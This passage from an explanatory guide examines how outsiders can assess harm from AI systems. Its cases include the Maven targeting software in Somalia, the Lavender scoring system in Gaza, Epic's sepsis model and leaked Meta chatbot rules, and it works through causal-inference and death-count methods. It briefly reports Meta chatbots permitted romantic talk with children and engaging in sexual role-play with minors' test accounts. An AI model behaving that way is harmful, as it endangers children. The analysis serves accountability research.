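Separate counts from New America, a think tank, fit this explanation. They put US strikes and ground raids in Somalia at 13 in 2016, 38 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 55 by October 2019 (Defense One, 2019). The total nearly tripled in 2017, when Maven was present for a month at most. Shabibi also names the looser rules as a factor, along with lower-level approval and greater use of private contractors.

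Whether total deaths or deaths per strike is the better measure of Maven's effect depends on why strikes increased. Maven's goals included finding more targets and finding them faster. If it succeeded, it caused some of the extra strikes, and the rate of deaths per strike doesn't show how many more people died as a result. If the new rules caused all the extra strikes, total deaths exaggerate Maven's effect. The evidence for why strikes increased is in the military's files.

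Better reporting could also make harm appear to rise. Airwars took over the Somalia records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in 2019, and its nine-month review found much more locally reported civilian harm than earlier tallies had. The review covered old strikes as well as new ones, but by then posts and witnesses were probably harder to find for a 2016 strike than for a recent one.

The totals also depend on which reports Airwars counts. For the whole campaign since 2007, its *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from better-sourced reports and 244 to 407 from all local allegations. Other countries also carry out strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for what counts as a US strike can include their attacks.

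The military's own figures are not a usable substitute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that US Africa Command claimed to have killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes since 2017. The same day, Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians. Experts cited by The Intercept (2020) said that looser targeting standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. If so, official figures could hide the harm the new rules caused.

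The start date of "December 2017" leaves it unclear whether the earlier or later period includes a US strike that killed five people in the village of Illimey on 6 December 2017. Local accounts described the dead as civilians, while the United States described them as al-Shabaab members. If the five are counted among the 79 deaths but belong in the earlier period, the totals become 30 and 74, a ratio of 2.5. If they are counted among the 25 but belong in the later period, the totals become 20 and 84, a ratio of 4.2.

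The second uncertainty is when anyone began to use Maven. Kraus, reviewing Manson's book, recounts that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found it could sometimes spot people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Maven therefore can't have affected strikes from the day it arrived, and outsiders don't know when it began to.

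### Whether AI increased harm

Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's article under headlines about rising civilian harm and subheadings about the lack of evidence that AI had reduced it. The article doesn't claim that AI increased the harm, though a reader could easily conclude that it did. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

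"No evidence that AI reduced harm" is a reply to claims that it does. Palantir, which built Maven's main software platform, told Shabibi that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians". The Somalia figures do not support that claim, but they also do not show that AI increased harm. Showing that would require comparing the 79 deaths with the number that would have occurred without Maven, which nobody observed. Maven added 19 deaths if the looser rules alone would have led to 60, but prevented 20 if they would have led to 99.

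The figures do make a very large benefit hard to believe. If Maven had prevented 90 per cent of civilian deaths, 790 civilians would have died without it, more than 30 times the total for the two years before.

### Stronger designs

The simplest improvement is a *comparison group*, which the same outside events affect but which does not use the system. In the invented case of the 81-year-old woman, suppose the average stay that her insurer covers falls from 22 days to 17 after it installs its model. Over the same period, stays at a rival insurer without a model fall from 23 days to 21. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

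(17 − 22) − (21 − 23) = −3 days

Economists call this *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that without the model, both insurers' averages would have changed by the same amount. Researchers look for support for this assumption by checking whether the averages moved together in earlier years. The method does not remove the effect of a change that affects only one insurer, such as new cost targets at the woman's insurer.

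Yemen is an uncertain comparison for Somalia, even though the United States had loosened its rules for parts of that country too, because outsiders cannot rule out that operations in Yemen also used Maven. According to Kraus, Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, and outsiders have no full list of them.

A *staggered introduction* gives researchers several start dates. Suppose the insurer installs the model in Ohio in January, in Texas in June and in Florida a year later. If stays shorten in each state soon after the model arrives there, a nationwide cost target is an unlikely explanation. Researchers should compare each state with those still waiting for the model, because a state where the model is already changing outcomes is a poor baseline. The design is weaker if the insurer started where it already expected stays to fall. Maven's spread across 60 sites might suit this method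 if the Pentagon released the dates.

*Decision thresholds* can provide better evidence. Suppose the insurer sends a case for early review only when the model predicts a stay of less than 20 days. Patients with predictions of 19.9 and 20.1 days are nearly identical, but the insurer treats them differently. A jump in early terminations at this threshold would be strong evidence that the model's output caused them. This *regression discontinuity* design measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, and it fails if staff adjust the inputs to move cases across it. The design also requires each patient's prediction, so outsiders would need a court order or pooled records.

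When data are missing, researchers can calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest answers that fit what they know. Suppose a leak revealed that 50 of the 153 later strikes in Somalia used AI, but not which ones. About 31 of the 153 harmed civilians. If none of those 31 used AI, the harm rate was zero for AI strikes and 30 per cent for the others. If all 31 did, the rate was 62 per cent for AI strikes and zero for the others. The data would therefore not show whether AI strikes were safer or more dangerous than the others.

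Classifying only the 31 harmful strikes by whether they used AI would be enough to calculate both rates of harm. If 20 of them had used AI, the rates would be 40 per cent with AI and 11 per cent without it. This gap would not prove that AI made strikes more dangerous, because commanders might use it mainly in crowded places. The classification may also be impossible, since the military could not tell Airwars whether AI had a role in the strike that killed al-Rawi in Iraq.

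### Counting the dead from incomplete lists

All these designs require a reasonable count of the people harmed, which is rarely available in wars. *Capture–recapture* estimates how many deaths nobody recorded. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose a hospital has a list of 600 people killed, an obituary website has 500, and 300 names appear on both. The website therefore has half of the hospital's names. If it also has half of all the dead, its 500 names are half of the total:

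600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 800 different people, so the estimate implies that 200 deaths are on neither.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose that 1,000 people did die, but hospital staff help families post obituaries. The overlap might then rise to 400, and the estimate would fall to 600 × 500 / 400 = 750, which is too low. If families instead post obituaries mainly when the body never reached a hospital, the overlap might shrink to 200 and the estimate rise to 1,500.

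Matching errors also affect the estimate. If 50 of the 300 shared names are missed because they are spelled differently, it becomes 1,200. If a bomb kills a whole family, there may be nobody left to add them to any list, which makes the estimate too low.

With a third list, analysts can estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other. They still have to make an assumption about people missing from all three, and they have no data on those people to test it.

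### Estimates for Gaza

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) applied capture–recapture to the Gaza health ministry's hospital lists and online survey, and to obituaries on social media. It estimated that 64,260 people died of traumatic injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024 (95 per cent confidence interval 55,298 to 78,525). This suggested that the ministry had missed 41 per cent of these deaths, although some critics had accused it of inflating the death toll.

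Two of the three lists came from the ministry, so they may not have been independent. Jamaluddine and colleagues fitted several models with different assumptions about how the lists depended on each other, and averaged the results. The choice of model makes a large difference to the estimate. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intervals from plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths.

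Spagat and colleagues used a household survey instead of the lists. Around New Year 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households in Gaza and asked what had happened to each of the 9,729 people who had lived in them on the day before the war. Respondents reported 393 violent deaths. After weighting the sample to match the population, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had counted 49,090, about 35 per cent fewer.

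The two estimates cover different periods, so it is better to compare the undercounts, 41 and 35 per cent. The two methods have different weaknesses but produced similar results, and the survey did not depend on the ministry's lists. This makes it very unlikely that the ministry had greatly exaggerated the total.

The survey's interviewers could not enter Northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people displaced from those areas. They also could not ask about households with no survivors, which would make the estimate too low. One of the ten teams recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and without its interviews the estimate falls to 64,100, still well above the ministry's count.

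The survey also contradicted some much higher claims, including an earlier projection that put indirect deaths at four times the violent ones. It estimated 16,300 deaths from illness and other non-violent causes, about 8,500 more than demographers would have expected in peacetime.

Israel long maintained that figures from Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry were unreliable. On 30 January 2026, Reuters (2026) relayed Israeli media reports, based on senior military officials, that the army now accepted a death toll of about 70,000 Palestinians in the war. A military spokesman replied that the reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*. The acceptance is therefore unofficial, though there were earlier signs of it. Herzi Halevi, a former head of the army, had put the dead and injured at more than 200,000, close to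 the ministry's figures at the time, according to ABC57's *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza*.

The officials accepted roughly the ministry's count, 71,667 in late January, rather than the higher totals that the two studies imply. They were still analysing how many of the dead were combatants. By June the ministry's toll had passed 73,000 (Shurafa and Magdy, 2026, *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000*).

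### Why a death toll cannot isolate the software

Israeli forces have chosen targets in Gaza with the help of AI systems, including Lavender, which marks suspected militants. It is impossible to tell from the death toll how many people died because of Lavender, since the toll also depends on how many civilian deaths commanders would accept per target, which bombs they used, how often they struck, and how many people were sheltering nearby.

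Suppose 30,000 of the 75,200 people died in strikes on targets that software had proposed. If officers would have found and bombed the same targets without the software, it made no difference to the total. If they would have bombed neither those targets nor others in their place, it contributed to all 30,000 deaths. A bigger survey would narrow the interval around 75,200, but the software's contribution could still be anywhere from zero to 30,000 deaths.

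### Epic's sepsis model

Researchers can learn much more when they can link a system's output to what happened to each person. Epic, a US company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Their hospital ran the model, so they had its scores and the patients' charts for 38,455 hospital stays.

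One measure of such a model is how often a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but Wong and colleagues found 63 per cent. At the alert threshold they used, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

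Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 another Michigan team found that the original model did little better than chance when counting only the predictions it made before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

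An inaccurate model can still help patients if its alerts make staff act sooner. In a trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, staff saw the model's warnings for a randomly chosen group of emergency patients, and those patients received antibiotics faster than the rest. Because the group was chosen at random, the faster treatment can be attributed to the warnings. Wong and colleagues had measured how well the model predicted sepsis but not how its alerts affected patients.

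### Bradford Hill's viewpoints applied to Somalia

Nobody outside the military can run a trial of Maven, so outsiders have to judge its effect from observation. Epidemiologists faced the same problem with smoking. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician whose research had helped link smoking with lung cancer, set out nine viewpoints for deciding whether an association is causal. He wrote that none of them could settle the question alone, and he did not mean them to be added up into a score.

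| Viewpoint | Question | Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Deaths rose 3.2-fold, deaths per strike 1.3-fold |
| Consistency | Does it recur in other places and studies? | One country and one set of records |
| Specificity | Does the effect point to this cause rather than others? | No, looser rules could produce the same rise |
| Temporality | Did the cause come first? | Unclear: strikes were already increasing, and the date of first real use is unknown |
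| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Unknown, because the number of AI-assisted strikes is secret |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, more targets found faster, with many false detections |
| Coherence | Does it fit the other known facts? | Partly: more strikes fit Maven's goals, but operators at first disconnected it |
| Experiment | Does adding or removing the cause change the outcome? | No trial, and no public dates for the disconnection |
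| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Weak, since few comparable systems have public casualty data |

Plausibility is the strongest of the nine here. The Barisha strike adds to it, because Maven reportedly found a vehicle that people had missed. But plausible mechanisms are easy to find, and advocates offer one for the opposite effect, in which better detection helps crews notice civilians.

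The association in Somalia is much weaker than in Hill's best-known case. He noted that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 20 to 30 times the rate of non-smokers, and it is hard to think of another difference between the groups that could explain so large a gap. In Somalia, a change of rules could explain much of the threefold rise. Maven may well have contributed to the deaths, but the figures are too weak to show that it did.

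The most useful missing record may be the dates when operators at Baledogle disconnected the software and began using it again. If strikes killed civilians just as often while it was off, Maven cannot have caused the early part of the rise. If deaths jumped when operators reconnected it and the rules did not change at that time, the case against it would be much stronger.

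## Leaks, whistleblowers and anonymous officials

People told a journalist that US special operators in Somalia had disconnected Maven's software, and the public would not otherwise know. When the people a system harms never see its output, often only insiders can provide evidence for the claims of involvement and contribution. Someone who was present can say whether the software was running, what it recommended, and what anyone checked before approving it. In the invented case of the 81-year-old woman, a single reviewer could tell her daughter whether reviewers normally open the charts.

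Insiders can also lie, exaggerate or misunderstand the organisation they work for, and the records that would expose this are usually the ones the operator withholds. Outsiders therefore have to look closely at who is talking and how they know.

### Documents, people and briefings

A *leaked document* can show what someone in the organisation wrote before any outsider asked about the subject, but it may be a forgery or a draft that nobody adopted.

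A *named whistleblower* can answer questions, under oath if necessary, and outsiders can check the person's job history. Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook, testified to the US Senate in 2021. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. That was a reason to doubt her claims about what executives intended, but it didn't affect what the company's own researchers had written.

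An *anonymous source* is safer but harder to check. Readers have to trust that the journalist knows who the source is and has confirmed the job they held.

In an *authorised briefing*, an official speaks with the operator's approval, often anonymously, so the published account can look exactly like a leak. The briefing is a form of selective release because the operator chooses what to disclose. It is most valuable when it includes something the operator would prefer not to admit.

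Journalists and investigators can apply the same checks to all of these, and some intelligence services turn them into formal grades.

- *Authenticity.* Compare a document's format, names and dates with known papers, and ask the operator to confirm it. Ask a person for proof of service or employment.
- *Position.* Find out whether someone in that job could have seen what they describe. A junior officer is a poor witness to cabinet strategy but a good one to how long a check took.
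- *First-hand knowledge.* Separate what the source did from what colleagues told them.
- *Motive.* A grudge does not make a claim false, but a claim that harms the source's own interests deserves more weight.
- *Independence.* Two newspapers that interviewed the same officer have one source between them.
- *Completeness.* Ask for the surrounding pages, and whether a later version replaced the document.
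- *The operator's reply.* Note what it denies, what it concedes and what it does not address.

Sources who pass most of these checks can still contradict one another, as anonymous officials have over the school strike in Minab.

### Six officers on Lavender

The best-known insider account of a military AI system is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published on 3 April 2024 in +972, a left-leaning Israeli magazine, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war in Gaza.

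They said Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns what known members have in common, such as patterns of phone use, and looks for the same features in everyone else. Officers decide how high a score makes someone a potential target. A second system, the Gospel, marks buildings. A third, called Where's Daddy?, alerts officers when a marked person enters the family home, where the air force can bomb them.

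The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found the system 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. To confirm a target's identity, they only had to check that the person was male.

The report's most quoted figures differ in how many sources support them. Four of the six officers said that 37,000 people were marked. The figure of 20 seconds per approval came from one, a senior officer called B., who was describing his own routine and said he had "zero added value as a human". B. added that a strike was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", so the 20 seconds covered only his check of the person's identity.

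The officers also disagreed about how many civilians the army would accept killing alongside a junior militant. One said up to 15 and another said up to 20, while B. said the limit began at 15, fell to five and then rose again. Accounts of the timing differed too. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened in the first week or two of the war. But Abraham's other sources said the blanket approval came about two weeks in, and that Lavender's full list went into the tracking systems some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, relatively few of those strikes can have followed the blanket approval.

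Disagreements like these suggest that the officers did not rehearse a common story, though they leave the scale of the practice uncertain. Some of the officers also approved of the method, so they had little reason to invent details that made it look careless. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that junior militants were not worth an analyst's time.

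### The military's denial

The Guardian published the military's full reply in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

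The military's denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said before. Abraham obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. The unit's commander had published a book in 2021 that explained how to build such a machine. Also in 2021, according to The Conversation, an intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post that Israel had won its first "AI war". These officers were promoting their work before the controversy, so they had no reason to help the military's critics, though they may have had some reason to oversell their work.

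The rest of the denial is easier to reconcile with the testimony. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts within a month. The military may have been describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they did under pressure. A directive that requires an independent examination is not evidence that anyone spent more than 20 seconds on it.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems. That is true of how often officers skipped checks, but much less true of whether the software scored people, because the lecture supports that claim independently of the six officers.

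### What 90 per cent could mean

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were marked in error, that is 3,700 people. This calculation assumes that "accuracy" meant the share of marked people who were correctly marked, and that the sample represented the whole list. With a sample of 400, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2,600 to 4,800 people.

Other meanings give very different answers. The table uses the same 37,000 and 90 per cent, plus invented figures where a meaning requires them.

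| What the 90 per cent describes | Added assumption | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked people who belonged to a military wing | None | 3,700 |
| The same, but for an earlier, stricter list of 20,000 | 30 per cent of the 17,000 added later were errors | 7,100 |
| Marked people with any affiliation to Hamas | One in six of them were civilian staff, such as police | 9,250 |
| Real militants whom the system found | There were 30,000 real militants | 10,000 |

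The last reading is unlikely because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked. The officers' testimony gives some support to the two readings before it. B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that when it defined Hamas operatives more broadly, Lavender began to mark police and civil defence workers. He said the number of people marked peaked at 37,000. If the sample came from a shorter, stricter list, its error rate would understate the rate for the longer one.

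The definition of an error is also unclear. Abraham writes that the check measured "affiliation with Hamas", but later treats the other 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. A police officer employed by Gaza's Hamas government could count as correct under the first definition and as an error under the second. The checkers also had to compare the names with existing intelligence, which may have been wrong in the same ways as the data that trained the model.

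None of these figures is a death toll, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list. The error rate also leaves out most of the civilians at risk. Suppose the air force bombs the homes of 1,000 marked men, each with five relatives inside, and everyone dies. At a 10 per cent error rate, 100 of the men were wrongly marked. A perfect list would have spared those 100 and their 500 relatives, but the other 4,500 relatives would still have died.

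### Reporting since 2024

Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed the lecture and concluded that it described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It identified the method as *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains a model on known cases and a much larger group of unconfirmed ones. It also confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not document when or where the military used any of these systems.

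Human Rights Watch also found what looked like an accidental leak by the operator. The code of the military's public evacuation website contained population figures, troop positions and attack counts for each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Human Rights Watch mapped the troop positions and found that they matched the front line in mid-November 2023. The match is good evidence that the data were authentic, because a forger would have had to get hundreds of blocks right. The data resembled press descriptions of a system for tracking evacuation, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military had used them for.

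In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The newspaper had reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, so its account supports the higher figure in Abraham's report much more strongly than another anonymous interview would. In 2026 Haaretz obtained internal documents about Server in the Sky, software on Israeli drones that detects and classifies targets in flight. Those documents are good evidence of what the drones can do, but not of how the software affected a particular strike.

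The biggest addition is *NAZA* (the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage), a documentary that opened at the Venice film festival on 10 September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *'NAZA'*, say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that the officers described a system that drew on thousands of hacked phones, and said that a child's phone picking up the words "daddy's home" was enough to trigger a strike.

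These 24 witnesses may overlap with the six from 2024, so adding the two counts could count some people twice. Abraham made both works, and the directors say they had already published some of the testimonies in earlier articles. Much expert analysis also relies on the officers' testimony, so it cannot confirm their accounts. For example, in *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss their finding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Their legal reasoning may be sound, but it takes its facts from the officers.

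The Israeli military rejected the film's allegations the next day, objecting that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities, or even whether they had served. i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts,'* (2026) reports that by 1 October the military's complaint was that the film relied on uncorroborated testimony from "junior intelligence personnel". Their rank is a good reason to discount what they say about national strategy, but not what they say about routine approvals, because junior personnel do that work.

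The most informative reply came from unnamed security officials in September. They told Ben Kimon (2026), in the Hebrew article *The Technology at the Centre of the NAZA Storm*, that the military does use algorithms to "incriminate" targets, its term for establishing that someone is a militant. They said at least two people are involved before any strike, in a chain that runs from an intelligence officer to a commander in the operations branch. The military had denied using AI for this purpose in 2024, so it had little reason to invent this admission. But the number of people who approved a target doesn't show what each of them checked, or whether any of them spent more than 20 seconds on it.

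The accounts still directly conflict on some points. A soldier in the film said that commanders had approved one strike expected to kill 500 civilians. A senior military source told Ben Kimon that this was baseless and that approvals never went beyond a few dozen. But the records and interviews behind The New York Times's report described a few strikes that commanders expected to endanger more than 100 civilians. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military also denies that AI selects targets. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, an interviewee argues that AI helps assess and reduce civilian harm.

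Together, this is strong evidence that software that scored people helped choose targets. There is also good evidence that it contributed to deaths, though this is harder to quantify. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made the high number of targets possible, since the army reported striking 15,000 in 35 days, or about 430 a day. If checking each target took an analyst an hour, 54 analysts working eight-hour days could have handled them, so the pace alone does not prove that the checks were hasty.

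Ben Daniel also cites a published account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets," and demanded that the army bring down buildings. This could mean that AI removed a real limit on the bombing, or that the bombing would have been just as heavy without AI.

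### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said that these passages were erroneous and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

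Meta's confirmation settled in a day the kind of question that outsiders have argued about for more than two years with Lavender. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, so the passages are hard to dismiss as one employee's draft. But Meta declined to release the revised version, so outsiders could not see what had replaced those passages.

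The document is strong evidence of the rules but weak evidence of what chatbots told children, because it did not record how often such conversations took place. The Lavender testimony was almost the reverse. Outside tests partly filled this gap. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests contrived. The leak made it harder to argue that such replies were accidents, because the company's own rules had permitted something close to them.

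### Who leaks, and what

People who leak are not a random sample of staff. Most of the soldiers in *NAZA* came from prestigious intelligence units. Abraham and Szor report that some spoke out of guilt or shame, and others out of pride in their work. An officer who spent an hour on every file would have had less reason to speak.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 officers rush their checks and the rest are careful. If 30 per cent of those who rush talk to a journalist but only 2 per cent of the careful ones do, the journalist hears from 30 officers who rush and 18 who are careful. Rushed checks would appear in 63 per cent of interviews but only 10 per cent of the work. This bias matters less for a claim that a rule existed. If the army told everyone to check only that a target was male, a few credible officers would be enough to establish that.

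Leakers also choose what to pass on, and some work for the people in charge. JURIST's *Israel court determines military intelligence leak jeopardized hostage rescue operations* (2024) describes the case of Eliezer Feldstein, an aide to Netanyahu accused of sharing classified military information that reportedly reached foreign media. Prosecutors alleged that he wanted to sway public opinion about negotiations over hostages in Gaza. A genuine document can still mislead if someone picked it from thousands because it helps one side.

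### What sources risk

*Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that Netanyahu had ordered the investigation and prosecution of the soldiers in the film by mid-October. The order suggests he believed they were real soldiers, whatever he thought of their accounts. Seniority gives leakers little protection. *Israel: Ex-prosecutor admits leaking soldiers' abuse video* (Saltz, 2025) describes the arrest of the military's former chief legal officer, who had admitted leaking footage of soldiers abusing a Palestinian detainee. The footage had led to charges against five soldiers.

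Checking a leak can expose the person behind it. In 2017 The Intercept showed US officials a copy of a secret report to confirm it was real. Investigators noticed creases that suggested someone had printed it. They found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison. Journalists can reduce this risk by retyping a passage or describing its contents, but this gives the operator less to confirm.

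The makers of *NAZA* faced a related choice about how much to show the military before release. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, senior officers were frustrated that they never received the film. Sending it could have helped the army identify the speakers, but because the filmmakers withheld it, viewers in Venice saw the claims three weeks before a detailed reply appeared.

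### Protection for AI workers

Employers can also silence staff by contract. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that could cost them their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after Vox published the terms. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of AI's risks were not yet regulated.

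California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this. It covers employees of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most powerful models, if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report violations of SB 53. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

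Employees can take such a report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

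The law would not protect most of the insiders in this section. It does not cover disclosures to the press, so it would not have covered giving Meta's rules to Reuters. It also would not cover a reviewer at the 81-year-old woman's insurer, because the reviewer does not work for a frontier developer and a wrongly ended nursing stay is far below the law's threshold for catastrophe. Other California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. A federal bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was written to cover a wider group of AI workers, including contractors.

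The European Union's whistleblower rules are broader. Since August 2026 they have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they protect people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report. But they don't cover classified information, and the AI Act exempts military systems. A European officer who revealed how an army's targeting software works would therefore get little protection from either law.

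## Satellite images, wreckage and device data

Physical evidence does not require anyone inside the organisation to talk, and much of it is outside the operator's control. Other companies own the satellites, missile fragments land in people's gardens, and the police may keep a crashed car. Investigators can often use such evidence to establish what was hit, when and by which weapon, but it is much harder to tell what any software did beforehand.

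### Images from before and after

The basic way to date damage to a building from satellite images is to find the last clear image that shows it intact and the first that shows it damaged. The damage happened between the two.

In April 2022 Russia claimed that the bodies on a street in Bucha, near Kyiv, had appeared only after its troops left at the end of March. The New York Times found from satellite images that dark objects the size of human bodies had appeared on the street between 9 and 11 March, when Russian troops still held the town. The images did not show who fired, but they disproved Russia's account of the timing.

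The detail in an image depends on its *resolution*, the width of ground each pixel covers. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so a car is roughly 15 pixels long and a one-metre hole in a roof is about three pixels across. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-metre pixels. These can show a destroyed warehouse, but a car is smaller than one pixel.

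Dates cause many of the mistakes. If a building is intact on 3 March and rubble on 8 March, and two air forces bombed the area that week, the images can't show which of them destroyed it. Satellite timestamps usually use universal time, so a strike in Tehran at 1 a.m. on 5 March is timestamped 9.30 p.m. on 4 March. Online maps also stitch together images from different days, and an investigator who treats the result as one photograph may date the damage wrongly.

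Sharp images can also be evidence of intent. Suppose four neighbouring buildings each have a hole near the centre of the roof, and bombs of the type used land within five metres of the aim point half the time. Stray bombs would be very unlikely to leave that pattern, so somebody probably meant to hit those buildings. But the holes would look the same whether the coordinates came from an analyst, an outdated database or a system like Lavender.

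### Radar when cloud hides the ground

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so unlike ordinary satellite cameras, they work through cloud and in the dark. To find damage, analysts often measure *coherence*, which is how closely the echoes from a patch of ground match between two passes of the satellite. It runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (identical).

1. Compare several pairs of images from before the event, to learn how much each patch normally varies.
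2. Compare an image from before the event with one from after it.
3. Flag the patches where coherence has fallen much further than usual.
4. Check the flagged patches against photographs.

An intact concrete building returns nearly the same radar echo each time, and its collapse lowers the coherence between echoes. Coherence also falls when trees move in the wind or builders put up scaffolding. It may hardly change if a missile enters through a window and leaves the roof standing.

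False alarms matter most when damage is rare. Suppose 300 of a city's 10,000 buildings are damaged, and the method detects 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 3 per cent of the rest. It would flag 240 damaged buildings and 291 undamaged ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Radar maps are therefore better evidence that a district was heavily bombed than that a particular house was hit.

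### Matching a video to a place and time

A video of an explosion is weak evidence until someone establishes where and when it was filmed. Investigators first check for older copies, because people often repost footage from earlier wars. They then list fixed features in the frame, such as a minaret, a water tower or the spacing of windows, and search satellite images for a place where they all line up. One minaret proves little in a city with hundreds, but a minaret, a bend in the road and a half-built block in the right order may fit only one street.

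Shadows can give the time of day. If a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. On a known date that happens at most twice, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a bang heard three seconds after the flash puts the explosion about a kilometre from the camera.

### When suppliers withhold images

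Journalists buy most of their sharpest satellite images from a few companies. The American companies depend heavily on the US government, their largest customer, and that dependence made this source of images unreliable in 2026.

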